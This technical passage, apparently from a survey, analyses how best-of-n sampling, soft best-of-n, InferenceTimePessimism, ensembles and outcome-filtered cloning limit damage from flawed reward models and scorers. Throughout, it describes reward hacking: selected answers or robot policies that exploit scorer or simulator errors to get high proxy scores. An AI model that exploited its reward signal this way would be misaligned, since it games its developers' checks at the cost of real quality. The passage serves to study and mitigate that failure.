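A developer can measure directly how true quality changes with n on a sample of prompts. OpenAI describes a method that covers every n up to N with a single pool of N answers per prompt. The developer ranks the answers by proxy score, from lowest to highest. Best-of-n sampling selects the answer at rank i from a random batch of n if the batch contains that answer and the other n − 1 all rank below it. The answer's weight is the probability of this happening, which is the number of ways to choose n − 1 answers from the i − 1 below it, divided by the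 number of ways to choose n from N. The weighted average of the answers' true values estimates the true quality that best-of-n sampling would produce.

With a pool of N = 1,000 answers and n = 100, the top 44 answers carry 99 percent of the weight, so raters can skip nearly all the others. The top answer has a weight of n/N, here 10 percent. As n approaches the size of the pool, the estimate for each prompt depends on very few answers, so the developer needs many prompts to get a stable average.

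The formula R = d(α − βd) can be used to extrapolate roughly beyond the measured range, because R/d plotted against d should be a straight line. Suppose selection improves answers by 0.50 standard deviations at n = 4 and by 0.80 at n = 64. The line through these two points has α = 0.77 and β = 0.18, which predicts a peak gain of 0.82 at about n = 256. Quadrupling the number of samples from 64 would therefore add only about 0.02 standard deviations.

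Where the peak falls is very uncertain. If the true gain at n = 64 were 0.75, the peak would be near n = 100, and if it were 0.85, near n = 1,100. A moderate n is safer because the curve is flat near its top and we cannot detect by extrapolation an exploit that was absent from the measured samples.

For tasks with right and wrong answers, the bell-curve model of Yano and colleagues also gives an estimate for individual problems. With mean scores μ_c for right answers and μ_w for wrong ones and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at about

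n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

This applies when right answers have the higher mean score and wrong answers the larger spread, as they did in 71 percent of the cases checked. The paper's stopping rule needs no labels. After at least 32 samples, it fits two bell curves to the scores, treats the one with the higher mean as the right answers and stops once the number of samples exceeds the estimate. With the smallest Skywork model and a budget of 8,192 samples, the rule used 28 percent fewer samples and left overall accuracy unchanged. In the backfiring cases, it recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, raising it from 3.7 to 7.9 percent.

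One reason to expect only partial success is that the estimate is extremely sensitive to the difference between the standard deviations. In the earlier example, where the means were 2 points apart and the standard deviations differed by 0.5, the turning point was about 3,000 samples. If the standard deviations differed by 0.6, it would be 260, and if they differed by 0.4, it would be 270,000. A few dozen scores are too few to distinguish these cases reliably.

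With a verifier, the developer can instead limit the number of attempts based on how much harm errors do. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, accepting an answer is worthwhile only when its chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 80 percent for c = 4. The developer can run a stricter check on a sample of accepted answers, group them by the attempt on which they passed, and stop at the attempt where the share of right answers drops below that level.

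## Selection rules that limit the damage from a flawed scorer

Best-of-n sampling has only one setting, n. Increasing it gives the imitator more chances to produce a good answer, but also raises the limit on how far selection can favor a scoring error. Suppose the imitator solves a hard problem once in 200 attempts and produces an exploit, a bad answer with a top score, once in 1,000. Finding a correct solution with 90 percent probability takes 460 samples, and a batch of that size contains at least one exploit 37 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues add that a developer may be unable to tell at what n answer quality starts to decline, especially for an individual prompt.

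Some other rules set the strength of selection separately from the number of samples, so the developer can draw as many samples as the budget allows. In a quantilizer, for example, the share q sets the strength.

### Soft best-of-n sampling

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced a rule for picking one of n sampled answers at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ·score). At λ = 0 the scores have no influence, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n sampling. If λ is fixed and n grows, each answer's probability approaches its base probability times e^(λ·score), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Aminian and colleagues proved that if scores lie between 0 and R, the KL divergence from the base model stays below λR nats however large n becomes.

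That limit is useful only if the range of scores is small. In the earlier example, one answer in 10,000 was an exploit that scored 10, while ordinary scores had a standard deviation of 1. With λ = 1 and a very large n, soft best-of-n sampling would select the exploit 57 percent of the time, because its weight of e¹⁰ more than offsets its rarity. If the developer first converts scores to percentiles and uses λ = 5, the exploit is only five times as likely as it would be without selection, or about one answer in 2,000. But the average selected answer ranks at the 81st percentile, about the same as with best-of-4 sampling.

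Khalaf and colleagues tested the rule on 60,000 answers to one prompt, with a scorer that was exact except in its top 5 percent, where higher scores meant lower true value. From about n = 50 upward, soft best-of-n sampling with the best λ achieved roughly 10 percent more true value than best-of-n sampling. Aminian and colleagues also found that softening reduced the decline at large n when the reward model was weak. Both comparisons use values of n too large for the scorer, so lowering n might achieve much of the same gain.

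An independent test on simulated robots found smaller benefits. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot model propose 75 short action sequences at a time and scored them with a simulator that contained deliberate errors. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8 percent of tasks safely. Softening raised the share from 48.7 to 53.0 percent when the simulator made the arm respond too weakly to commands, from 47.8 to 52.2 percent when it made the arm respond too strongly, and from 44.5 to 45.8 percent when the predicted object positions were noisy.

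Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so a difference of four points is only about one and a half standard errors. The researchers also picked the best of four λ values using the same episodes, so the reported gains are probably too large.

### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Best-of-Poisson is a variant of best-of-n sampling that draws a random number of samples. Its only setting is μ, the average number of samples beyond the first. Selection makes no answer more than μ + 1 times as likely as it was under the original model. But the method still keeps the top-scoring answer, so setting μ too high lowers the true value of the answers, just as setting n too high does in best-of-n.

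Khalaf and colleagues published it with HedgeTune, a method for choosing n, λ or μ. HedgeTune needs a set of answers with both proxy scores and true values, which the developer might get once from an expensive judge. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles, then finds the setting at which the average true value stops changing. For soft best-of-n sampling, this is the λ at which percentile and true value have zero covariance among the selected answers. As long as the covariance is positive, favoring higher scores still selects better answers.

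The researchers also used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts to study selection with small reward models trained on the preferences of a larger one. A well-chosen n, λ or μ avoided the decline. When a scorer was misleading throughout, the best λ was 0, which means no selection on top of the imitator.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem, wrong as stated, that the average true value has at most one peak or trough as selection gets stronger. Suppose answers are worth 1 if they score between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1 percent, and 0 otherwise. The average value under best-of-n sampling is 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 50 and 0.99 at n = 5,000. A developer should therefore compute the whole curve instead of accepting the first setting where its slope is zero.

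### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues designed InferenceTimePessimism to limit large density ratios. Its inputs are the number of samples N and a penalty strength β, and it works as follows:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the threshold t for which the amounts by which scores exceed t average β, counting lower scores as zero.
3. Give each answer a weight of (score − t)/β, or zero if it scores below t.
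4. Go through a second batch of N answers and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, so that an answer with the highest possible score is certain to pass. Return the first accepted answer, or one more unselected sample if none passes.

Suppose answers score 1, 2, 3 or 4 equally often and β is 0.75. The threshold is then 2, because the excesses over it are 0, 0, 1 and 2, which average 0.75. The method accepts every answer that scores 4, half of those that score 3 and none of the others.

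An answer's weight is also its density ratio. These weights maximize the average score minus β times the chi-squared divergence. This divergence is half the average squared difference between the density ratio and 1, with the average taken over the base distribution. Squaring heavily penalizes even a few very large ratios. A KL penalty restricts them less and leads to the exponential weights of soft best-of-n sampling. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the chi-squared weights cannot exceed 11, while the exponential factors reach e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

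Let ε again be the scorer's typical error on the imitator's samples and C the average density ratio of some better way of answering. Once N is large enough, InferenceTimePessimism falls short of that better way by at most a constant times

ε√C + βC + ε²/β.

N doesn't appear in this expression, so drawing more samples cannot weaken the guarantee as it does with plain best-of-n sampling. Huang and colleagues say that performance does not degrade with N, but they add in a footnote that it may decline if it starts out above the bound.

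The best β is ε/√C, so choosing it requires knowing both the scorer's error and how well the imitator covers good answers. A β ten times too large or too small roughly quadruples the expression. Reaching the best guarantee also takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε, somewhat more than best-of-n sampling needs at its best setting.

On GSM8K with the weak OASST reward model, InferenceTimePessimism raised Phi-3-Mini's accuracy by 0.9 percent, while best-of-8,192 sampling lowered it. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-8,192 did slightly better than InferenceTimePessimism, and many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favored InferenceTimePessimism, because the researchers chose the best β for it but kept n at 8,192.

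Sriraman and Block proved that earlier approaches are suboptimal when the aim is to win comparisons rather than to raise average true value. They proposed a simple variant of best-of-n sampling that provably avoids overoptimization by that measure.

### Marking down atypical answers

InferenceTimePessimism treats two answers with the same score alike, even if one is ordinary and the other bizarre. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) introduces a method called caution that lowers the score of the bizarre one. It trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers from the imitator. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar answers, so its error measures how atypical an answer is. Caution subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's score and selects the answer with the highest result. Training the network requires prompts but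 no human ratings.

The researchers trained the network on answers to grade-school math problems from GSM8K and tested it on other GSM8K problems and two harder sets. The imitator was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and the scorer was OASST.

| Test | Scorer alone, best n | Scorer alone, n = 512 | Scorer with caution, n = 512 | Caution penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
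| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution raises accuracy by nearly 10 points over the scorer alone at n = 512, but by less than 2 points over the scorer alone at its best n. The paper's figure of 15.5 percent is the relative gain of the method's peak over the scorer alone at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, which goes beyond mathematics, accuracy with caution still falls from a peak of 18.5 percent to 11.0 percent. Ignoring the scorer and choosing the most typical answer works better on both harder sets.

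One reason may be formatting. Yu and colleagues show a long, wrong answer that lacked the required final line. It ranked first of 1,000 by score and 996th with the penalty.

More elaborate prediction networks predicted the features more accurately but led to worse answers being selected, probably because they also predicted well on atypical answers. Predicting the features of a random network instead of the reward model's worked much less well. The developer still has to know how reliable the scorer is to choose the size of the penalty, since a less reliable scorer calls for a larger one. The penalty can also reject an unusually good answer along with the exploits.

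### Ensembles of scorers

Another option is to average several scorers, so that an answer wins only if it scores well with most of them. Averaging five scorers cuts the variance of their independent errors to a fifth but leaves shared errors unchanged. If half of each scorer's error variance is shared, the total falls by only 40 percent.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much this helps. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which also set the sample of text each model saw, and made five reward models from each. On two of the tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

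For summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n sampling with a single large scorer beat the model without selection in 85.3 percent of comparisons, as judged by a still larger reward model. Averaging five scorers from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3 percent, and averaging five from different runs raised it to 90 percent. More cautious ways of combining the scores, such as subtracting their standard deviation from the mean, made little difference overall.

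Some errors were common to all the scorers. When the researchers trained a chat model by reinforcement learning against an ensemble, the share of answers written as lists rose to about half, compared with 8 percent in the preference data. All the scorers gave lists high scores, so comparing their scores did not reveal the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same limit. Training with several evaluators made the reward smoother, but accuracy still fell late in training while the reward kept rising.

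Developers can also weight the scorers unequally. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) fits the weights to a set of answers with known true values, then selects by the weighted score. Khattar and colleagues fitted weights for their robot's safety and progress scores in a similar way. In one group of tasks, the robot completed 43 of 50 episodes safely, compared with 34 under soft best-of-n sampling with the original weights. But the new weights hardly changed the results across 57 tasks with the same simulator error, and worsened them with a different error.

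### A check the planner can run

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) works out how hard a robot can safely search when it chooses actions by a reward learned from human preferences. At each step, the planner simulates 256 plans that vary the actions of a policy cloned from demonstrations. It scores and weights the plans, then carries out the first action of their weighted average.

Let w be a plan's weight relative to an equal share, s the square root of the average of (w − 1)², and σ the standard deviation of the scorer's error across the plans. The true gain from selection is then at least the gain in score minus σ·s, and no better guarantee is possible if only σ is known. The weights that InferenceTimePessimism uses give the best guarantee when β is chosen so that β·s = σ. The planner can check this condition at every step from its own weights. If σ is at least as large as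 the standard deviation of the scores, no search can guarantee a gain, and the planner should weight all plans equally.

In the example with scores from 1 to 4, β = 0.75 is the right choice when σ is 0.83. It raises the average score by 1.17 points, and scorer errors can cancel at most 0.92 of that, which leaves a gain of at least 0.25. Always taking an answer that scores 4 raises the average by 1.5 points, but errors can cancel up to 1.44 of that, which could leave a gain of only 0.06.

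The planner still needs a value for σ. Bakshi and Bose estimate it from 100 pairs of the planner's own plans, ranked by true return. If the scorer orders a share c of the pairs correctly, its scores have a correlation with true return of about ρ = sin(π(c − ½)), and σ is the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − ρ²). Ordinary accuracy tests can't replace this estimate, since one scorer ordered 88 percent of held-out pairs correctly but had a correlation of only 0.07 with true return on the planner's own plans. Disagreement within an ensemble underestimated σ by a factor of up to 2.8.

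The table shows average returns for opening a drawer and sliding a plate, with successful runs in parentheses.

| Method | Drawer, 500 simulated comparisons | Drawer, 300 human comparisons | Plate, 500 simulated comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy without search | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| Hard search | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| Hard search, ensemble mean minus standard deviation | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) |
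| Calibrated rule | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |

The calibrated rule succeeded every time, but the cloned policy did even better without any search. With the human comparisons, the rule avoided failure by not searching at all. It beat the cloned policy on a simulated hopping robot, with a return of 539 compared with 502. In these tasks, the rule mostly prevented harm and seldom made selection worthwhile.

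Collecting better data helped more. When half of the 500 drawer comparisons came from the planner's own behavior, hard search scored 834 instead of 504. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the score to 975, above the cloned policy's.

### Errors on ordinary samples

Most of these rules assume that the scorer is reliable on typical samples and fails mainly on rare ones. Suppose that half the imitator's answers to a question contain a common misconception, and that the scorer was trained on ratings from people who share it. These answers are typical, so a penalty on unusual answers does not lower their scores. An ensemble trained on the same ratings also scores them highly. Selecting only these answers doubles their probability, which is a density ratio of 2, so a limit of 10 or 20 does not prevent it.

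Calibration doesn't help either if it relies on the same raters who trained the scorer. In the planner study, the robot opened the drawer in only five of ten runs when one of the two researchers both trained the scorer and ranked the 100 calibration pairs. It succeeded in all ten when the other researcher ranked the pairs.

Khattar and colleagues found a similar limit with a rule that rejected every action the simulator predicted to be unsafe. On the same saved situations, the rule missed and selected 95 unsafe actions with five candidates and 161 with 75. A developer who knew how large such errors were could select less strongly, but even with no selection, half the answers in the example would contain the misconception.

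## Filtering and weighting demonstrations by outcome

A developer can also select before training, by choosing which demonstrations the imitator learns from. In robotics and game playing, records of demonstrations often include the outcome of each attempt. Offline reinforcement learning learns from a fixed record of situations, actions and rewards, without making new attempts. The total reward of one attempt, or episode, is its return, which serves as the proxy score here.

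Filtered behavioral cloning, the simplest way to use the returns, trains an ordinary imitator on only the top fraction of episodes by return. Because the filter accepts or rejects whole episodes, it keeps the clumsy actions in good episodes and discards the good actions in bad ones. Weighting methods instead score each action separately.

### Weighting actions by advantage

The advantage A of an action is how much higher the return is after that action than the average return from the same situation. Let μ(a) be how often the demonstrators took action a in some situation. The developer wants new probabilities π(a) with the highest possible average advantage, subject to a limit on their KL divergence from μ. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, solve this problem with a Lagrange multiplier β, which acts as a price per nat. The quantity to maximize is then

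Σ π(a) · A(a) − β · Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/μ(a)).

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another brings no gain, so A(a) − β · ln(π(a)/μ(a)) must have the same value for every action. Solving for π gives

π(a) = μ(a) · e^(A(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To train a model toward π, the developer runs ordinary cloning on the record and multiplies the penalty for each action by e^(A/β). Soft best-of-n sampling applies the same kind of exponential factor to fresh samples.

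With β = 1, an average action has a weight of 1, an action with an advantage of 5 has a weight of 148, and one with an advantage of −5 has a weight of 0.007. In a batch of 256 actions, one with a weight of 148 would carry 37 percent of the total weight if the rest were average. Peng and colleagues found that occasional very large weights can make training unstable, so they cap the weights. A cap of 20 would reduce that action's share to 7 percent. Capping also limits the damage if the advantage estimate of 5 was wrong.

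The strength of selection depends on the scale of the rewards as well as on β. If advantages are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the KL divergence is σ²/(2β²). With β = 1, that is 0.5 nats for σ = 1 but 4.5 nats for σ = 3, about as much as best-of-240 sampling. Earlier methods adjusted β during training, but Peng and colleagues keep it constant, so their method doesn't hold the KL divergence to a chosen limit. These figures are per action. Over an episode of 100 actions, 0.5 nats per action adds up to 50 nats, far more than the 2.3 nats from keeping only the top tenth of episodes.

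This method, known as AWR, developed from reward-weighted regression, which Peters and Schaal introduced in 2007. The older method uses the return in the exponent instead of the advantage. Suppose returns are around 10 from an easy starting position and around 0 from a hard one. With β = 1, actions from the easy start get about 22,000 times the weight of those from the hard one, so the model learns almost nothing about the hard start. AWR avoids this by subtracting the average return for each situation, which is predicted by a model called a critic. This change greatly improved the results in Peng and colleagues' experiments.

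*Q-Value Weighted Regression* (2021), a follow-up to AWR, bases the weights on a learned estimate of each action's value. Critic-filtered methods use such estimates to filter rather than weight, cloning an action only if the critic predicts a positive advantage. Using the critic's estimate instead of the recorded return makes a large difference when outcomes depend on luck.

### Luck in the record

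Suppose a risky action gives a reward of 100 a tenth of the time and −50 otherwise, for an average of −35, while a safe action always gives 10. The record contains 500 episodes of each. Fifty of the risky episodes happened to get 100, the highest reward in the record. The table shows the average reward a perfect clone would get if trained on episodes selected by filters of different strengths.

| Share kept | Average recorded return of kept episodes | Risky share of kept episodes | Average return of the clone |
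|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −12.5 | 50% | −12.5 |
| 55% | 18.2 | 9% | 5.9 |
| 10% | 55 | 50% | −12.5 |
| 5% | 100 | 100% | −35 |

A light filter removes the losing gambles and improves the clone. A heavier filter also removes the safe episodes, and keeping only the top 5 percent teaches the clone to always gamble. The recorded returns are all correct, but each measures a single outcome of an action rather than the action's average return. The gap between the two acts like scoring noise, and it is larger for the gamble, which is the worse action. Recording a million episodes instead of a thousand would not help, because the share of lucky gambles would stay the same.

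The cross-entropy method applies this filter repeatedly. It draws a batch of solutions, keeps the highest-scoring percentage, fits a new distribution to them and draws again. The skrl software library's version, documented in *Cross-Entropy Method (CEM)*, selects the situations and actions from episodes whose return reaches a chosen quantile, so each round is much like filtered cloning on new data. Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013) showed in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* that when evaluations are noisy, the method optimizes a quantile of the scores rather than their mean.

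In the gambling example, only a tenth of the gambles win, so a round that keeps a share q multiplies the risky action's frequency by about 0.1/q. The risky action takes over if q is below 10 percent and dies out if q is above it. The method in effect compares a percentile of the two actions' payoffs rather than their means, which are −35 for the risky action and 10 for the other. With q = 5 percent, it compares the 95th percentiles, which are 100 and 10. With q = 20 percent, it compares the 80th percentiles, which are −50 and 10.

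Goschin and colleagues also provide a variant, Proportional CE, that optimizes the mean. Once all payoffs are shifted above zero, weighting in proportion to payoff favors the better action, because each action's total weight is its frequency times its average payoff. Exponential weights don't have this property. With β = 20, a winning gamble gets a weight of e⁵, or about 148, and the clone gambles 90 percent of the time, for an average return of −30.5.

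Subtracting the average return for the situation doesn't help here, because it reduces the exponent by the same amount for both actions. AWR's derivation uses an action's average advantage, but the algorithm estimates that advantage from the rewards recorded after the action, so it can give a large weight to an action whose rewards were high only by luck. Peng and colleagues reduce this noise by replacing part of the recorded future rewards with the critic's prediction, which worked somewhat better than using recorded returns alone. But that can't correct for luck in the immediate reward.

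A critic that predicts the average return of each action would give the risky action an advantage of −22.5 and the safe one +22.5, relative to the overall average of −12.5. With the same β of 20, the clone would then gamble only 10 percent of the time and get an average return of 5.7. The critic needs enough examples of each action to learn these averages, but unlike the filter, it improves with more data.

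### When filtering is enough

Filtering works best on a large record of mixed quality. *Decision Transformer* (2021), a paper mainly about imitators that take a target return as an input, compared cloning on different shares of the data with conservative Q-learning (CQL). CQL, a widely used form of offline reinforcement learning, trains a critic to give cautious estimates and then optimizes a policy, the rule for choosing actions, against them. The table shows the paper's results averaged over four simulated tasks, three in locomotion and one in reaching, on a scale where an expert scores 100.

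| Source of the record | All data | Top 40% | Top 25% | Top 10% | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One partly trained agent | 60.7 | 61.4 | 59.5 | 59.7 | 51.9 |
| The same kind of agent throughout its training | 18.6 | 37.5 | 45.9 | 53.7 | 35.1 |

When all the data came from one agent, filtering made almost no difference, perhaps because its better episodes were mostly lucky. The other dataset contained episodes from every stage of training, and keeping only the top tenth nearly tripled the score. CQL's averages are low partly because it did badly on the reaching task.

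The filter did much worse when data were scarce. On four Atari games, the researchers used only 1 percent of a large dataset, or 500,000 steps. They scaled scores so that a professional player would get 100. On Pong, cloning the top tenth scored 2.5, cloning everything scored 85, and CQL scored 112. On Breakout, the scores were 29, 139 and 211, in the same order. *Decision Transformer* also notes that the only way to find the best share to keep is to test the resulting policies, so it calls the method unrealistic.

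Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, avoided this problem by fixing the rule in advance. They kept the top 10 percent of episodes, or only the successful ones when the data recorded just success or failure. On nine locomotion datasets where all the reward came at the end of an episode, filtered cloning averaged a score of 78, compared with 39 for plain cloning and 41 for CQL. In two simulated robot-arm tasks, keeping about a sixth of the episodes raised the success rates from 46 to 94 percent and from 45 to 84 percent. CQL reached 60 percent on one task and zero on the other.

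Late rewards are hard for CQL because its critic has to estimate how much each earlier action contributed to them. In *Decision Transformer*, moving all the reward to the end of the episode cut CQL's score on one dataset from 111 to 9. Filtered cloning uses only each episode's total reward, so the timing doesn't affect it. In another test, an agent had to pick up a key and later reach a door. The training data was 1,000 episodes of random actions, with an expected success rate of about 3 percent. A policy cloned from only the successful episodes succeeded 70 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for CQL.

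Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, argue for the other side. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound on how far plain cloning falls short of the best policy is

(C − 1) · H/2 + S · H/N,

where H is the effective length of the task, S the number of possible situations and N the amount of data. C measures how poorly the record covers what the best policy would do, and equals 1 if that policy produced the record. Filtering can lower C by removing bad episodes, but keeping a share q also reduces the data to qN, which makes the second term 1/q times as large. This fits the pattern of good results on large mixed records and poor ones on small records.

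The bound for filtered cloning still grows in proportion to H. Kumar and colleagues prove that offline reinforcement learning can achieve a shortfall that grows only with the square root of H if noisy data cover the situations the best policy encounters well enough. Making a task four times as long then doubles the bound for reinforcement learning but quadruples it for cloning. This is partly because a critic can combine parts of different episodes. Suppose one robot reaches a doorway and then gets lost, while another starts at the doorway and reaches the goal slowly. A strict filter might discard both episodes, though together they contain a complete route.

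In three simulated manipulation tasks, CQL trained on noisy data succeeded 86 to 92 percent of the time, while cloning the same amount of expert data succeeded 15 to 33 percent of the time. Kumar and colleagues didn't include filtered cloning, so the results don't show how much of the gap a filter could have closed. They also tested a method that trains a critic on the recorded behavior and uses advantage weights to improve on that behavior once. On Atari games, it did significantly worse than CQL, which improves its policy repeatedly.

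With expert data from the same manipulation tasks, careful tuning raised CQL's success rate from 12–23 percent to 24–52 percent, so some of its poor results elsewhere may reflect its settings. Filtered cloning is a strong choice when data are plentiful and success is clear at the end of each episode. Offline reinforcement learning is more useful when good behavior is scattered across many imperfect episodes.

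### Robots that learn from their own attempts

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, uses advantages to train robots for work such as folding laundry and making espresso. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe its method, called RECAP. It begins with a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements, pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The method then repeats three steps:

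1. The robot attempts the task, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. An operator may take control to correct mistakes.
2. A critic learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure.
3. The critic estimates each action's advantage, and the program labels the action positive if the advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise. The model trains on all the actions with these labels as an extra input. When the robot works, it always receives the positive label.

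Asking an ideal model for positive actions has the same effect as filtering with a critic. If 40 percent of the actions in a situation are positive, each positive action becomes 2.5 times as likely and the negative ones disappear. But the network also learns from the actions a filter would discard. A developer can strengthen the label's effect at run time, but Amin and colleagues warn that strengthening it too much pushes movements to extremes and makes the robot move aggressively. They prefer to control how strong the selection is by changing the threshold.

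On espresso and varied laundry, training on the robot's own experience more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections raised output by 50 percent. Box assembly output, with 960 attempts per round, fell at first and then doubled after the second round. The researchers restarted training from the original pretrained model each time, which they found useful for preventing drift.

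Amin and colleagues also trained a model with AWR on the same laundry data. It succeeded reasonably often but worked much more slowly than the model trained with RECAP. They argue that weighting methods waste data because they give many actions almost no weight. The evidence comes from one task, though the comparison slightly favored AWR because the data came from robots already trained with RECAP.

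The rewards cover only success and time, so the method selects for whatever the success label includes. In one experiment, the researchers counted a folded shirt as a success only if its collar was centered and faced up. The earlier policy often failed this test, but after two rounds of 600 attempts the robot passed it 97 percent of the time. The method would not have corrected a defect that the label ignored, such as a fold that strained the fabric, and the defect might have become more common if it saved time.

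For precise tasks, Physical Intelligence later introduced RL tokens, which connect the large model to a small policy trained by reinforcement learning. The small policy adapts the robot's behavior within minutes or hours of practice, without retraining the large model.

### Choosing which demonstrations to keep

When all the demonstrations succeed, their outcomes don't show which ones a robot should copy. A way of grasping a cup may work well for human hands but often fail when a robot imitates it. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) use the robot's own results to choose among demonstrations. They train a policy on all the demonstrations and run it, then train a classifier to tell its successful runs from its failures. They use the classifier to filter the original demonstrations and train a new policy on those that remain. Success rates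 rose by 15 to 35 percentage points over the policy trained on all the demonstrations.

*CUPID* (2025) estimates how much each demonstration contributes to the trained policy's success and removes the harmful or redundant ones. It found that selecting demonstrations by intuitive measures of quality can produce worse policies than selecting them at random. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports the same finding. This is probably because a demonstration's usefulness depends on what the model learns from it, which a score for smoothness or speed may not capture.

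*Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) instead scores demonstrations by how much situations and actions reveal about each other. On the simulated task Can, this filter improved performance by more than 10 percent over training on all the data. On a harder real-world task, putting a pen in a cup, training on the filtered half of the data worked better than training on a random half, but training on the full set worked slightly better than either. The paper suggests that hard tasks need more data even if some of it is poor, which is consistent with filtering having hurt performance on Atari.

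The same experiments show how a test can make a scoring method look better than it is. A rival filter based on a value function did well on several real robot tasks, partly because the researchers had deliberately recorded poor demonstrations that were much longer than the good ones. A score that favors short demonstrations would easily identify the poor ones. It might be far less useful on a real dataset where careful operators take longer than careless ones.

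### Where errors enter

Errors in the recorded outcomes affect all these methods to different degrees. In one of the robot-arm tasks that Omori and colleagues used, 244 of 1,500 episodes succeeded. If the success check had also passed 5 percent of the failures, filtering would have kept about 63 failed episodes, which would have made up a fifth of the training data. But each failed episode's share of the data could have grown to no more than about five times what it was before filtering. With exponential weights, the damage grows with the size of the error, because overstating an action's return by 5 multiplies its weight by 148 when β = 1.

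| Method | Effect of an error in the recorded reward | Effect of an error in the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered cloning | Admits bad episodes or removes good ones | None, since it has no critic |
| Reward-weighted regression | Multiplies an action's weight by e^(error/β) | None, since it has no critic |
| AWR with recorded returns | The same, up to the clipping limit | Changes the weight of a whole situation, but hardly the ranking of actions within it |
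| Critic-filtered cloning | Misleads the critic | Admits or removes an action if the error crosses the threshold |
| RECAP | Misleads the critic through wrong success labels | Gives actions the wrong label |
| CQL and similar methods | Misleads the critic, including about earlier actions | Can draw the policy toward overrated actions |
| Filtering by the robot's own results | Misleads the classifier | The classifier, which takes the critic's place, may discard useful demonstrations |

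A threshold limits the effect of very large errors by the critic. In RECAP, an action that the critic greatly overrates gets the same positive label as one it rates just above the threshold. The method always labels human corrections positive, without using the critic. This assumes that the corrections are good, although Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality.

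Full offline reinforcement learning is more exposed to critic errors because it searches for the actions with the highest estimated value. The algorithm that Kumar and colleagues analyze also uses the best estimate in each situation to calculate the value of earlier actions, so one overrated action can inflate the estimates for all the actions leading to it. To counter this, the algorithm subtracts a penalty that is larger for actions with fewer examples in the data. *Decision Transformer* conjectures that optimizing against a learned critic makes such caution necessary, and that methods that only imitate can do without it. A critic-based filter falls between full offline reinforcement learning and pure imitation, because it can favor an overrated action, but only one that appears in the data.

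New attempts can reveal errors that earlier data doesn't show. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that methods like RECAP let developers test a policy on the robot between updates. It also warns that a policy trained in a learned simulator may exploit the simulator's errors and appear to earn high returns, so simulated results cannot replace physical measurements.

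## Asking an imitator for a high score

A filter discards some episodes, so the imitator learns nothing from them. Return conditioning keeps every episode and gives the model the outcome as an input. A developer labels each episode with its reward, trains the model to predict the actions from the situation and the label, and then gives it a high-reward label at run time. RECAP does the same with a label for positive advantage.

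### Decision Transformer and RvS

*Decision Transformer* turns an episode into a sequence with three items for each step: return-to-go, situation and action. The return-to-go is the reward still to come. If an episode earned 2, 0 and 5 points in its three steps, its returns-to-go are 7, 5 and 5. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, learns to predict the next action from the most recent steps (20 to 50 in most of the experiments).

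At run time nobody knows the outcome yet, so the developer supplies a target score, such as 7. If the model's first action earns 2 points, the program lowers the target to 5, and the model chooses its next action. This continues until the episode ends.

*RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) showed that the method doesn't need a transformer. Its network has two hidden layers and receives only the current situation and the target, expressed as average reward per remaining step. On 12 locomotion datasets, where an expert scores 100, it averaged 54.7. Decision Transformer averaged 57.0, cloning the top tenth of episodes averaged 56.2, and cloning all episodes averaged 39.6.

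The label can also describe a goal, such as a location in a maze. On six maze datasets, models given a goal averaged 53.5, and models given a target return averaged 25.6. In a simulated kitchen the difference was larger, 54.0 against 1.0, although cloning without any label scored 51.5. Emmons and colleagues suspect that a goal carries spatial information that helps the model generalize.

### A request reweights actions as a filter does

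Let β(a|s) be how often the demonstrators took action a in situation s, and P(g|s,a) the share of those cases that ended with return g. By Bayes' rule, a perfectly trained model with the target g chooses a with probability

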